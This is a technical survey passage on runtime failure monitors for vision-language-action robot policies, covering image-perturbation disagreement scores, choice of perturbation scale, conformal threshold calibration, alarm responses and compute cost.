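Perturbing the whole image tests whether a decision is fragile, while perturbing a single region tests whether the decision depends on that region. If the region is irrelevant to the task, the correct action stays the same, so a covered target can't explain a change in the policy's action.

Irrelevant objects affect VLA models. Valle and colleagues tested five relations, and adding an object away from the target caused the most violations in 14 of 20 model-task combinations. This held even under their most lenient threshold, which tolerated paths up to 0.3 metres apart. A runtime monitor can alter the irrelevant objects already in the image, though it can't add real ones to the scene.

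Hancock and colleagues do this with a system called Bring Your Own VLA, or BYOVLA, which works in four steps:

1. A general vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives the first image and the instruction and lists the objects and background areas that don't matter for the task. A segmentation model finds their outlines.
2. BYOVLA alters one listed region at a time. It blurs objects and adds random noise to backgrounds, because blurring a background changed the actions too little to measure.
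3. It runs the policy on the original and altered images and averages the distance between the predicted hand movements over the action chunk. For Octo, a policy with random outputs, it averages five pairs of chunks. For OpenVLA, which they ran deterministically, it needs one.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, BYOVLA edits the region. It paints over an object as though it weren't there, or recolors a background until the policy is no longer sensitive to it. The policy then acts on the edited image.

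In its last step, BYOVLA changes the input the policy acts on, whereas a monitor would only raise a warning after measuring the change in the policy's actions.

To set the threshold, Hancock and colleagues blurred irrelevant objects in the first images from 60 environments in BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations. Three quarters of the resulting action changes were below about 0.005 metres. After a few trials in their own toy kitchen, they lowered the threshold to 0.002 metres for objects and chose 0.001 metres for backgrounds. This adjustment suggests that a threshold from one workspace may not suit another of a different size.

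Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a real arm, using Octo to put a carrot on a yellow plate. Each method had 30 trials with distracting objects on the table. Octo normally succeeded 67 percent of the time. The distractors lowered its success rate by 40 percent, and BYOVLA restored it to the normal level. Removing every irrelevant object without first measuring whether Octo was sensitive to it did not restore the success rate. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training images contained such clutter, so a table with all of it painted out was unfamiliar. With a distracting background, BYOVLA raised Octo's success rate by about 25 percent over 15 trials.

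The results are less clear for OpenVLA, which had to put an eggplant in a pot. It succeeded every time without distractors, and distractors lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 points, but removing all the irrelevant objects recovered as much, so measuring sensitivity had no obvious benefit here. With 15 trials per method, that gain is three or four extra successes. BYOVLA tests only the regions that GPT-4o lists, and GPT-4o often missed some of the pot lids on the stove.

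In one variation, Hancock and colleagues altered the image several times with different amounts of blur or noise, instead of drawing several action chunks from a single altered image. Octo's success with BYOVLA hardly changed. This version is closer to the disagreement score, but the experiments measure whether editing sensitive regions helps the policy, not whether a large action change predicts failure.

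Image regions that seem irrelevant to the task may also matter to a policy that is working well. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) masked different parts of the image during complete episodes. Masking the background lowered average success for every model they tested. The models differed in what they relied on most. Replacing the target object with background lowered OpenVLA's success by 48 percentage points on average, while replacing the robot's own body lowered it by 69. For π0.5, hiding the target caused the largest drop, 76 points. A monitor that perturbs backgrounds should therefore allow for some action change during normal operation and respond only when the change is larger than usual.

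BYOVLA needs another model to propose regions. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores every part of the image using random masks. The method divides the image into patches, hides a random selection of them by blurring them, and runs the policy again. After 100 random masks, a patch's score is roughly the average squared change in the action across the masks that hid it.

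Suppose an image has three patches, showing a cup, a gripper and a poster. Hiding the cup and poster changes the action by 9, hiding the gripper and poster changes it by 4, and hiding the cup and gripper changes it by 13. Each patch's score is the average change when it was hidden, which is 11 for the cup, 8.5 for the gripper and 6.5 for the poster. These results fit a policy that ignores the poster. The poster's score would then be above zero only because it was always hidden together with a patch that mattered, so the ranking is more informative than the scores themselves.

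Zhang and colleagues then compute what share of the highest-scoring patches lies in areas irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. They don't count the table as irrelevant if the task needs it for support. For π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, this share correlated at −0.77 with the success rate, so the policy tended to succeed less often on tasks where it relied more on irrelevant areas. This was the strongest result among five cut-offs for "highest-scoring." The correlation compares average success across tasks, and a measure that ranks tasks well may not detect when the policy is about to fail within an episode.

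The method is too slow to use during operation, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for offline analysis. It also assumes that there is one right action at each moment. When two grasps are equally good, hiding a patch of wall may make the policy switch from one to the other, and the patch then gets a high score.

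## How the size of the perturbation changes the result

A suitable kind of change can still make a poor test if it is too weak or too strong. For example, shifting an image by 100 pixels instead of 4 may push the cup out of the picture. The perturbation scale is the size of the change, such as the standard deviation of pixel noise or the number of pixels in a shift. It affects both how large the disagreement scores are and how well they separate good decisions from bad ones.

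### The small-noise formula

Suppose the monitor adds an independent random number to every pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the noise is small enough, the policy responds almost linearly, so doubling the change in a pixel doubles the resulting change in the action. Let *J*(*j*, *p*) be the change in action dimension *j* per unit change in pixel value *p*. With noise *e*(*p*) on each pixel value, the policy predicts

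*a*(*j*) ≈ *a*₀(*j*) + Σₚ *J*(*j*, *p*) · *e*(*p*),

where *a*₀ is the original action. The numbers *J*(*j*, *p*) form the policy's Jacobian at this observation, a table with one row for each action dimension and one column for each pixel value. For a 224 × 224 color image and seven action dimensions, the table has more than a million entries. A large entry means that a slight change in that pixel value noticeably changes that part of the action.

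Because the noise values are independent, the variance of dimension *j* is σ² times the sum of the squared entries in row *j*. Averaging over the *d* dimensions gives the expected disagreement score:

*D* ≈ σ² · ‖*J*‖² / *d*, where ‖*J*‖² = Σⱼ Σₚ *J*(*j*, *p*)².

The squared Frobenius norm ‖*J*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *J*. For a chunk of *H* actions, the Jacobian has *H* · *d* rows, so *H* · *d* replaces *d*. Dividing by *K* instead of *K* − 1 lowers the average score by the same factor at every scale.

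Suppose a toy policy has three pixel values and two action dimensions, and its Jacobian has the rows (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The squared entries add up to 9. With σ = 0.1 the score is 0.01 × 9 / 2 = 0.045, and doubling the noise to σ = 0.2 quadruples the score to 0.18.

A threshold that works at one scale is therefore invalid at another. If the toy policy's normal score is 0.045 and the alarm threshold is 0.1, doubling σ raises the normal score to 0.18 and sets off the alarm at every normal moment. Halving σ lowers the score of a fragile moment from 0.3 to 0.075, so the alarm misses it. Small image shifts follow roughly the same rule, because a shift of two pixels changes most pixel values about twice as much as a shift of one.

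Where the formula holds, changing σ multiplies every observation's score by the same factor. The ranking of the observations stays the same, apart from chance differences between noise draws, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. A substantial change in AUROC therefore means that σ is too small or too large for the formula to hold.

The Jacobian also limits how much harm noisy observations can do. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on how much less reward a policy gets than an expert when the policy's observations contain errors. One term of the bound is λ · ε, where ε is the largest observation error and λ is an upper limit on the size of the Jacobian. Small errors therefore add little to the bound when sensitivity is low, while high sensitivity allows a large loss but doesn't show that one will occur. The bound also contains a term for the policy's original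 error in imitating the expert, which remains even if λ is zero.

### When the change is too small

A very small change may be lost before it reaches the policy. If a program stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes a value only when it exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. That happens to fewer than one in a million values. A 224 × 224 color image has about 150,000 values, so roughly nine in ten altered copies would be identical to the original.

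Resizing an image also weakens noise. Halving its width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, which cuts the disagreement score to a quarter. The meaning of the scale therefore depends on where in the image pipeline the monitor applies the change.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested image classifiers, networks that assign an image to one of several classes, and found that rotating a set of 28 × 28 retinal scans by 2 degrees left every image unchanged. The outermost pixels are 13.5 pixels from the center along each axis, so the rotation moves them by less than half a pixel in either direction, and the method rounded each position to the nearest pixel. A robot monitor with the same defect would always report perfect agreement.

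Policies that output tokens add another rounding step. Suppose an idealized policy computes a continuous value between −1 and 1 and assigns it to one of 256 equal bins, each 2/256, or about 0.0078, wide. If a perturbation shifts the value by 0.001 and the value is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bin, it crosses into the next bin 0.001/0.0078, or about 13 percent, of the time. In the other 87 percent of cases, the token stays the same and the measured disagreement is zero.

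When the value crosses a bin boundary, the decoded action jumps by 0.0078, almost eight times the true shift. Two equally fragile decisions can therefore get very different disagreement scores depending on where they lie in their bins. A shift of 0.02 always crosses two or three boundaries, so the measured change is about 0.016 or 0.023, much closer to the true shift. OpenVLA selects the highest-scoring token instead of rounding a continuous value, but a perturbation still doesn't change the decoded action until another token's score becomes the highest.

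For policies with random outputs, sampling noise can hide a small effect. In the earlier example, noise made up 4 of the 4.25 mm² of variance. Doubling the perturbation scale there would raise the part due to the input from 0.25 to 1 mm², but the total by only 18 percent. The two parts would be equal at four times the original scale. Starting every copy from the same noise makes smaller perturbations usable.

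### When the change is too large

A large perturbation can produce images that the policy was never meant to handle. Disagreement is then high for both sound and poor decisions, as it is with an unsuitable kind of perturbation.

The range a policy can handle differs between policies. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, ran VLA models on corrupted images and recorded how often they completed the task. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, success rates fell as follows (in percent, with 5 the most severe level):

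| Policy | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 55.5 | 20.5 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.4 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 40.3 |
| π0.5 | 92.0 | 76.1 | 65.6 | 47.7 |

At severity 3, OpenVLA lost almost two thirds of its successes and OpenVLA-OFT lost less than a fifth, so a perturbation scale that suits OpenVLA-OFT would probably be far too large for OpenVLA. The loss also depended on the task. At that severity, OpenVLA-OFT lost only about 3 points on the suite that tests spatial layout, compared with 17 on the long tasks. These figures measure success over whole episodes, not disagreement, so like MarMot's driving check they set a cautious upper limit on the perturbation size for a monitor.

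Keller and colleagues give more specific numbers for pixel noise on SmolVLA, a small flow-based model. They treat noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.08 as leaving the correct action unchanged, and noise of 0.35 as blatant corruption. They observed no drop in success rate at 0.08.

They also trained two policies separately and measured how much their predictions differed on the same image. With noise of 0.08, this difference distinguished noisy starting images from clean ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59). When noise of 0.35 began in the middle of a rollout, the AUROC was 0.98. The two tests used different stages of the task, and neither perturbed the input to predict failure. Still, the results suggest that noise of 0.08 is safe for SmolVLA and that at 0.35 a monitor would mostly measure the policy's reaction to ruined images. Even between 0.01 and 0.08, the small-noise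 formula implies a 64-fold increase in scores.

The most direct evidence on how perturbation size affects error detection comes from image classifiers. Kalita and Singh altered each image in six ways: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. They combined the share of alterations that left the predicted class unchanged with the change in the network's confidence, and used this score to separate correct predictions from errors. They then raised the strength of all six alterations together, from level 1 to level 5, on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

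The AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.903 at perturbation level 1 to 0.755 at level 5. Plain confidence, the highest class probability on the unaltered image, had an AUROC of 0.920 at every level because it doesn't depend on the perturbations. When Kalita and Singh chose the best level using a separate set of images, they selected level 1 in 40 of 42 runs. Level 1 was the mildest they tried, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker perturbation would have worked better.

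### Pixel distance is a poor guide

Perturbations that change pixel values by the same amount may affect the action differently, so pixel change is probably a poor basis for setting their scales. The small-noise formula assumes independent noise on each pixel, but many perturbations change pixels together. Suppose an action depends on the contrast across an edge, with Jacobian entries of 1 and −1 for the pixels on either side. Independent noise with variance σ² on each pixel gives the action a variance of 2σ². Adding the same brightness to both pixels does not change the action, however large the amount, because the two effects cancel.

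Kalita and Singh measured this mismatch in classifiers. For each alteration at level 1, they compared the average distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) with the share of predictions that changed class. These results are averages over four convolutional networks:

| Alteration | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: predictions changed | Retinal scans: distance | Retinal scans: predictions changed |
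|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Contrast × 1.1 | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the images about half as far as brightness did but changed nearly eight times as many predictions. Noise moved them a seventh as far as brightness did but changed twice as many predictions. The same alteration can also have a very different effect on other images. The noise moved the CIFAR-10 images and the retinal scans equally far but changed more than three times as many predictions on the retinal scans.

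The JPEG result probably has more to do with image resolution than with lost information. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so each block spans a quarter of its width. On two collections of larger photographs, 96 and 150 pixels wide, the same compression changed only 5.1 and 3.2 percent of predictions. Lost information is an unlikely explanation. Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model classify 360 altered images from the three collections without seeing the original labels, and it chose the original class every time.

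For a robot, matching perturbations by their effect on the action makes more sense. An engineer could run each perturbation on recorded successful rollouts and adjust its scale until the typical action change is about the same for all of them. Otherwise, a monitor that pools several perturbations into one variance will mostly measure the effect of the strongest one. Matching can't show which perturbation detects failures best, but it keeps the comparison from depending on an arbitrary choice of units.

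### Sweeps on robot policies

No published experiment appears to vary the size of an input perturbation on a robot policy and measure how well the resulting action disagreement detects failures. Mahato and Ren tested input jitter on OpenVLA, but they describe the jitters only as small and report a single setting, at which detection was close to chance. That result could mean that disagreement does not predict this policy's failures, or that the jitters were too weak or too strong. Testing a range of jitter sizes would help distinguish these explanations.

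The nearest parallel is Lee and Har's weight perturbation. They added random matrices to some of the weights and varied a multiplier, also written σ, that sets the size of those matrices. This σ doesn't measure pixel noise, so its values don't carry over to images. How the results change with σ is still informative, because too little or too much disturbance could cause similar problems in both methods.

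| Policy and setting | Best σ | AUROC at best σ | Range with similar results |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 0.6 | 0.892 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | 0.05 | 0.958 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| π0.5, real arm | 0.10 | 0.750 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The best values for the two policies in simulation differ by a factor of 12. This may be partly because Lee and Har perturbed the vision encoder in OpenVLA-OFT but the vision-language part of the network in π0.5. But even when they perturbed the same part of π0.5, the best value on the real arm was a sixth of that in simulation. The real arm used a separately fine-tuned version of π0.5 with a different camera and longer action chunks, so the move from simulation to reality isn't the only possible cause.

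On the real arm, AUROC was 0.720 at σ = 0.05, 0.750 at 0.10 and 0.740 at 0.15. It then fell to 0.655 at 0.20 and 0.400 at 0.30, where successes tended to score higher than failures. The value used in simulation, 0.6, is twice the σ at which the score had already stopped identifying failures on the real arm.

These figures come from 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts, which form 200 success-failure pairs. The difference between 0.720 and 0.750 is six pairs. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 from a sample this small has a standard error of about 0.10, so the data don't show which of the three lowest settings is best. The drop to 0.400 is much harder to explain by chance.

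Disagreement scores are attractive partly because they need no training on examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect on a real robot. Lee and Har set their alarm threshold from successful rollouts alone. But they needed the 10 failures to choose σ, because they compared AUROCs, which can't be computed without failures. Tuning σ can therefore require the kind of data that the method was supposed to avoid.

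The need to tune σ may be modest, because one value can evidently remain useful when the scene changes, though it may not work for a different policy or robot. In simulation, Lee and Har chose σ on ordinary LIBERO tasks and then kept it fixed for π0.5 across 12 suites with altered objects, positions or surroundings. On the real arm, they chose it with a green cup and tested it with a black one.

### A way to choose the scale

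Because the robot never executes actions from altered copies, one set of recorded rollouts is enough to test every scale. Lee and Har worked this way on their real arm, comparing methods offline on the same stored inputs. For input perturbations, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Record rollouts.** Store the policy's inputs, its random starting noise if it uses any, and the outcome of each attempt. Keep these rollouts separate from those that will later set the alarm threshold and from those for the final test.
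2. **Find the lower limit.** Check that the altered copies still differ from the original after resizing and rounding. Then run the policy several times on unaltered copies to measure its sampling noise. The perturbation should add clearly more disagreement than that.
3. **Find the upper limit.** Let the policy perform the task on altered images in a simulator or another safe setting. A scale at which success barely falls is acceptable. Somewhat larger ones may also work.
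4. **Sweep the range.** Try scales that differ by factors of about two, and compute the scores of all the rollouts at each one.
5. **Plot detection against scale.** Prefer the middle of a flat region to a single high point, which may be an accident of a small sample. Even with 100 failures and 100 successes, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03.
6. **Freeze the scale.** Set the threshold only afterward, using scores computed at that scale.

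For pixel noise, dividing the average score by σ² provides a check that needs no failures. In this invented example, σ is in steps of the 0-to-255 pixel scale:

| σ | Average score (mm²) | Score / σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 25.7 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 60 | 0.23 |

The last column is nearly constant between 2 and 8, as the small-noise formula predicts. Below that range it rises, because sampling noise of about 0.1 mm² makes up much of the score. At 16 it drops, perhaps because the predicted motions have reached the limit of what the policy can output. An engineer with no failures to test on could choose a value of about 4. The score would then measure the policy's local sensitivity, but it would still be unknown whether that sensitivity predicts failure.

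Any change to the camera, the image preprocessing or the policy requires a new check. If a new camera has twice the resolution in each direction and the same field of view, a 4-pixel image shift moves the cup's apparent position half as far. By the quadratic rule, the score falls to about a quarter of its previous value and may never reach the old threshold.

Retraining the policy can have the same effect. *RobustVLA*, by Zhang and colleagues, proposes a training method that penalizes sensitivity to the observation, so it should lower disagreement scores. If an engineer keeps the old threshold, the check will raise fewer alarms, even in situations where the retrained policy is no more likely to succeed.

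## Turning scores into alarms

Once the perturbation is chosen, a monitor produces one disagreement score per inference. To turn these scores into alarms, it usually smooths the recent ones, compares the result with a threshold, and triggers a response, such as stopping the arm, if the result stays above the threshold long enough.

### Smoothing and persistence

A single high score may mean little, since a reflection can disrupt a policy's predictions for one image and then disappear. Lee and Har, who perturb weights instead of inputs, therefore average the five most recent scores. Suppose scores are normally 1 and the alarm threshold is 3. A single score of 5 raises the average only to 1.8, too low to trigger an alarm. If the scores stay at 5, the average rises to 1.8, 2.6 and then 3.4, so the third high score triggers the alarm. If the policy executes ten actions per inference, the alarm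 comes 20 actions after the first high score.

MarMot, the driving monitor that Ayerdi and colleagues built, gives more weight to recent images. If *u*(*t*) is the score for image *t*, then

filtered score at *t* = Σᵢ *u*(*t* − *i*) / *i*, for *i* from 1 to 10.

The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 2.93, so filtering turns a steady score of 0.1 into 0.293. The threshold must therefore be based on filtered scores too. A one-image spike counts for about a third as much as a sustained score of the same height, compared with a fifth in the five-score average. The rover's camera records about ten images per second, so the filter covers roughly one second.

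Agia's monitor, which compares successive action chunks without altering the input, adds up all the scores since the start of the attempt. The running total can reveal a policy that is slightly erratic throughout. But it never falls, so a slow attempt that is going well may eventually cross the threshold.

Averaging doesn't protect against a very large spike. One score of 20 among scores of 1 lifts the five-score average to 4.8 and keeps it there for five checks. A rule that requires consecutive unsmoothed scores to cross the threshold would ignore the spike. Mahato and Ren start a warning only after two consecutive threshold crossings. The warning lasts three steps, and a five-step cooldown follows, which keeps one disturbance from setting off a string of warnings.

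### Three threshold rules

These rules come from monitors with different scores, but each would work with any score.

| Source of the rule | Data from normal operation | Threshold | False-alarm rate it aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayerdi and colleagues (altered images) | All images from seven laps | 1.1 times the highest filtered score | None stated |
| Mahato and Ren (internal activations) | All steps of a run with unaltered images | 95th percentile | 5% of steps above the threshold |
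| Lee and Har (altered weights) | The highest score of each successful rollout | A rank that depends on the number of rollouts | At most 5% of successful rollouts |

Ayerdi and colleagues would have preferred to fit a probability distribution to normal scores and choose a threshold for a given false-alarm rate. No standard distribution fitted the scores of some monitors they compared, so they set the threshold 10 percent above the maximum normal score. Ranking the laps by their highest scores still gives a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If an eighth lap is no different from the first seven, each of the eight is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new lap has a 1/8 (12.5 percent) chance of exceeding the old maximum. The 10 percent margin lowers this chance by an unknown amount. Its effect also depends on whether the monitor reports variance or standard deviation, because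 a 10 percent increase in variance is only about a 5 percent increase in standard deviation.

In 30 further laps of the same circuit, none of MarMot's five relations raised a false alarm, though that could happen by chance even if the true rate were nearly 10 percent. On a second circuit, with broken lines and an extra line inside the track, the horizontal flip raised false alarms in three of 35 laps, so a threshold set on one track evidently doesn't carry over perfectly to another.

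Mahato and Ren's percentile is easier to interpret, but it fixes the share of calibration steps above the threshold at 5 percent, however good the score is. Most users care more about how often the robot interrupts a task.

### From checks to complete attempts

A rollout of 600 actions in chunks of ten involves 60 checks. If each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

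1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45.

If a rollout has 60 independent checks, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95 percent. Lowering that to 5 percent would require a rate of about 0.085 percent per check, or one in 1,170, and estimating such a rare event takes thousands of normal checks. Real checks aren't independent, because consecutive images look alike. This usually lowers the chance of any false alarm in a rollout but makes false alarms cluster.

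Mahato and Ren measured 3.32 to 6.05 warnings per episode with unaltered images. Their monitors used the network's internal activations, not action disagreement, and the threshold was set on the same episodes. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA often failed even with unaltered images.

The warning counts also show roughly how much the persistence rule helped. Warnings lasted three steps each and were active for 2.6 to 4.9 percent of the time, which implies episodes of roughly 375 steps. If each step had crossed the threshold independently 5 percent of the time, requiring two crossings in a row would have left slightly less than one warning per episode. The measured counts are about four to seven times as high, so high scores must have come in runs, which a two-step rule can't filter out.

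### Conformal calibration, worked through

Split conformal calibration treats the whole rollout as the unit. Lee and Har take *N* successful rollouts, keep only the highest smoothed score from each, and sort these maxima. For an allowed false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest, where

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 rollouts and α = 0.05, (50 + 1) × 0.95 = 48.45, so *k* = 49. The threshold is the 49th smallest maximum, which is also the second highest.

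The reason is the same ranking argument as for the eighth lap. When a new successful rollout joins the other 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places. It raises a false alarm only if it lands in one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9 percent. With the 48th smallest as the threshold, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9 percent, which is over the limit. An ordinary 95th percentile can set the threshold too low in this way. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that uses the uncorrected percentile, therefore treats its error level as approximate.

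A small calibration set makes the threshold sensitive to outliers and limits how low the bound can go. At 5 percent, the formula needs at least 19 rollouts. With 20, as on Lee and Har's real arm, the threshold is the highest of the rollouts' maximum scores, so one odd rollout determines it. *VLA-FAIL* reports that with 20 calibration rollouts, a single outlier could raise the threshold enough for some methods to miss many failures. Agia calibrated on only ten rollouts for a real robot. With ten, even setting the threshold at the highest maximum gives a bound of 1/11, or about 9 percent.

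The 5 percent false-alarm rate is also an average over the calibration sets an engineer might collect. With 50 rollouts per set, about 28 percent of sets produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 5 percent, and about 3 percent produce one with a rate above 10 percent.

If the alarm has a persistence rule, the calibration should include it. Suppose a rollout has the scores 2, 9, 3, 6, 7 and 2, and an alarm requires two consecutive crossings. Taking the lower score from each consecutive pair gives 2, 3, 3, 6 and 2. This rollout raises an alarm only if the threshold is below 6, so its calibration score should be 6. Using 9, the highest single score, would keep the guarantee but set the threshold higher than necessary, and the monitor would miss more failures.

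### What the guarantee covers

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the rollouts, including the new one, would not change their joint probabilities. This is plausible when the same policy does the same mix of tasks in the same room, but not after someone changes the lighting, retrains the policy or gives the robot a new task. Steps within a rollout are not exchangeable, because the start of a reach differs systematically from the grasp.

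Even under familiar conditions, the guarantee applies only to the false-alarm rate across all tasks combined. Lee and Har calibrate with five rollouts from each of ten tasks. If all the false alarms fell on one task, an overall rate of 3.9 percent would mean a rate of 39 percent on that task.

The guarantee also covers only successful rollouts. A monitor that output random scores would satisfy it, but would flag failures about as rarely as successes. Agia points out that guaranteeing failure detection would also require calibrating on failed rollouts. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) use both kinds to bound false alarms and late or missed detections together. On unseen tasks, their monitor, which reads the policy's internal state, met the false-alarm target in only 40 to 86 percent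 of the runs they had certified, compared with 0 to 21 percent for other methods.

People most want a monitor in unfamiliar conditions. Lee and Har kept their threshold unchanged when they altered the scenes, and they state that the guarantee no longer applied there. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes calibrating on known tasks as standard practice, since new tasks aren't available yet.

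In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used their system, FAIL-Detect, to monitor two-armed robots folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Its scores did not involve perturbing the input. When the researchers started with a crumpled towel or supplied one in a new color, thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged every rollout, including the successful ones. They note that the successes were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps have counted as failures.

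That objection has some merit. *FailureSpot* (2026), another study of failure detection, separately marks the moment when a robot that has gone wrong recovers and goes on to complete its task. A warning before that moment may have been correct, even though it would count as a false alarm if warnings were scored by final outcomes.

### Thresholds that vary with time

A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the most delicate part of a task. Suppose disagreement is normally about 1 while the arm crosses the table and 4 while the fingers close around a handle. A threshold of 5 avoids false alarms during the grasp, but a score of 3 during the crossing would not trigger an alarm, even though it is three times the normal level.

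FAIL-Detect's threshold follows the normal course of the scores instead. Xu and colleagues split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. From one group they compute the average score μ(*t*) at each time step and a scale *s*(*t*), which can be larger where scores normally vary more. For each rollout in the other group, they find the largest excess over the average, in units of *s*(*t*). A high percentile of these excesses is *h*, and the threshold is

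μ(*t*) + *h* · *s*(*t*).

Because *h* comes from each rollout's largest excess, the false-alarm bound still applies to the whole rollout.

Xu and colleagues measured the benefit by replacing the constant threshold on Agia's chunk-comparison score with a varying one. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings. When the robot had to put a square nut on a peg, which took about 151 steps in a successful attempt, the average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119. The alarms' weighted accuracy improved in five settings and worsened in three. A disagreement score would probably gain less speed, because Agia's score is a running total, and a threshold based on the totals of complete rollouts is bound to produce late alarms.

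A varying threshold can be wrong when the robot moves faster or slower than usual. If the grasp normally happens at steps 40 to 50, the threshold is high then and low again by step 55. A slower robot that grasps at step 55 will have a normal grasping score of 4, but the threshold will be set for easy motion, so the monitor will raise a false alarm. The threshold will also be too lenient at steps 40 to 50, while the robot is still crossing the table. Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because unfamiliar conditions can change execution speed, and *VLA-FAIL* used one because its episodes varied in length.

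*ReAP* (Liu, Qing et al., 2026) also considers thresholds based on the fraction of the task completed, or on a few broad stages. These would handle a uniformly slow robot better, but nobody knows during an attempt how long it will take. A monitor could switch thresholds at physical events, such as the gripper reaching the target, if it could detect those events reliably.

The allowed error rate, α, is a separate choice. Xu and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.2 and found no single best one. They recommend a low α where false alarms cause serious problems and a higher one where they don't.

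### Responding to a warning

Liu and colleagues list stopping, replanning, switching to a fallback strategy and asking a person as possible responses. For vehicles, Ayerdi and colleagues mention handing control to a human driver, slowing down and stopping. Agia adds that erratic motion needs a fast response because it may cause a collision, while an arm that has stopped making progress can wait.

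Mahato and Ren tried three simple responses to a warning in simulation: ending the attempt, repeating the previous action, or sending the simulator's null action while the warning lasted. They wanted to see whether a score could trigger a response at all, and they stress that none of the three responses diagnoses the problem or recovers the task.

Repeating the last action can itself cause a failure. If the action means "move 10 mm down," three repetitions lower the hand by another 30 mm, perhaps into the table. If it specifies a position, repeating it holds the arm still. A null action stops the arm's commanded motion but still includes a gripper command, and if that command is "open," the robot drops whatever it is holding. A harmless pause may achieve nothing, because a deterministic policy that receives the same image afterward will predict the same action.

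Replanning has the same difficulty. A policy with random outputs can try again with different noise, but a deterministic one needs a new observation, which the robot might get by backing away from the object. Hancock and colleagues' system instead edits the image when sensitivity exceeds its threshold. Slowing down allows more checks per centimetre of motion, but a threshold that varies with time then no longer matches the robot's progress.

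Asking a person is safer if enough of the calls are justified. Suppose a robot makes 200 attempts a day and fails in 20. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the monitor makes nine needless calls during the 180 successes. If it also catches 15 failures, 15 of its 24 calls are justified. If a better policy fails only four times and the monitor catches three of those failures, about ten of the 13 calls are needless, and the person may start to ignore all of them.

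Responding to an alarm also changes the rest of the rollout, so the conformal bound applies only to the first alarm. Until then, the robot behaves just as it did during calibration. Once it has paused, backed away or received help, it is in a kind of rollout that the calibration set didn't contain. Bounding later alarms requires calibrating with the response switched on.

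## Compute cost and how to reduce it

A monitor that uses *K* altered copies needs *K* forward passes on top of the one that produces the robot's action, and it has to alter the image *K* times. If the passes run one after another, each taking time *T*, and each alteration takes time *p*, one decision takes

(*K* + 1) · *T* + *K* · *p*.

Hancock and colleagues give OpenVLA's speed as 6 Hz (six passes per second) on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. That figure dates from OpenVLA's release in 2024. One pass takes about 167 milliseconds, so a decision that uses the original image and four altered copies takes 833 milliseconds. The rate falls to 1.2 Hz, even if altering the images takes no time. An arm moving at 20 cm per second would travel 17 cm between decisions instead of 3.

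Newer policies leave more time for the check, mainly because they predict several actions at once and the robot can keep moving during the next inference. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (Waseem and Hassan, 2026) times seven VLA models on an H100, a data-center processor, and calculates a time budget for each. The paper assumes that the robot executes one action every 50 ms and requests a new chunk of actions when about half of the current one is left. The budget is the time until those remaining actions run out. π0.5 has four actions left, so its budget is 4 × 50 = 200 ms. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so its budget is 50 ms. The last two columns of the table below extend these figures to a disagreement check.

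| Policy | One pass | Budget | Five passes in sequence | Altered copies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 104 ms | 50 ms | 519 ms | 0 |
| π0.5 | 112 ms | 200 ms | 558 ms | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 ms | 150 ms | 212 ms | 2 |
| GR00T N1.7 (flow-based) | 75 ms | 350 ms | 375 ms | 3 |
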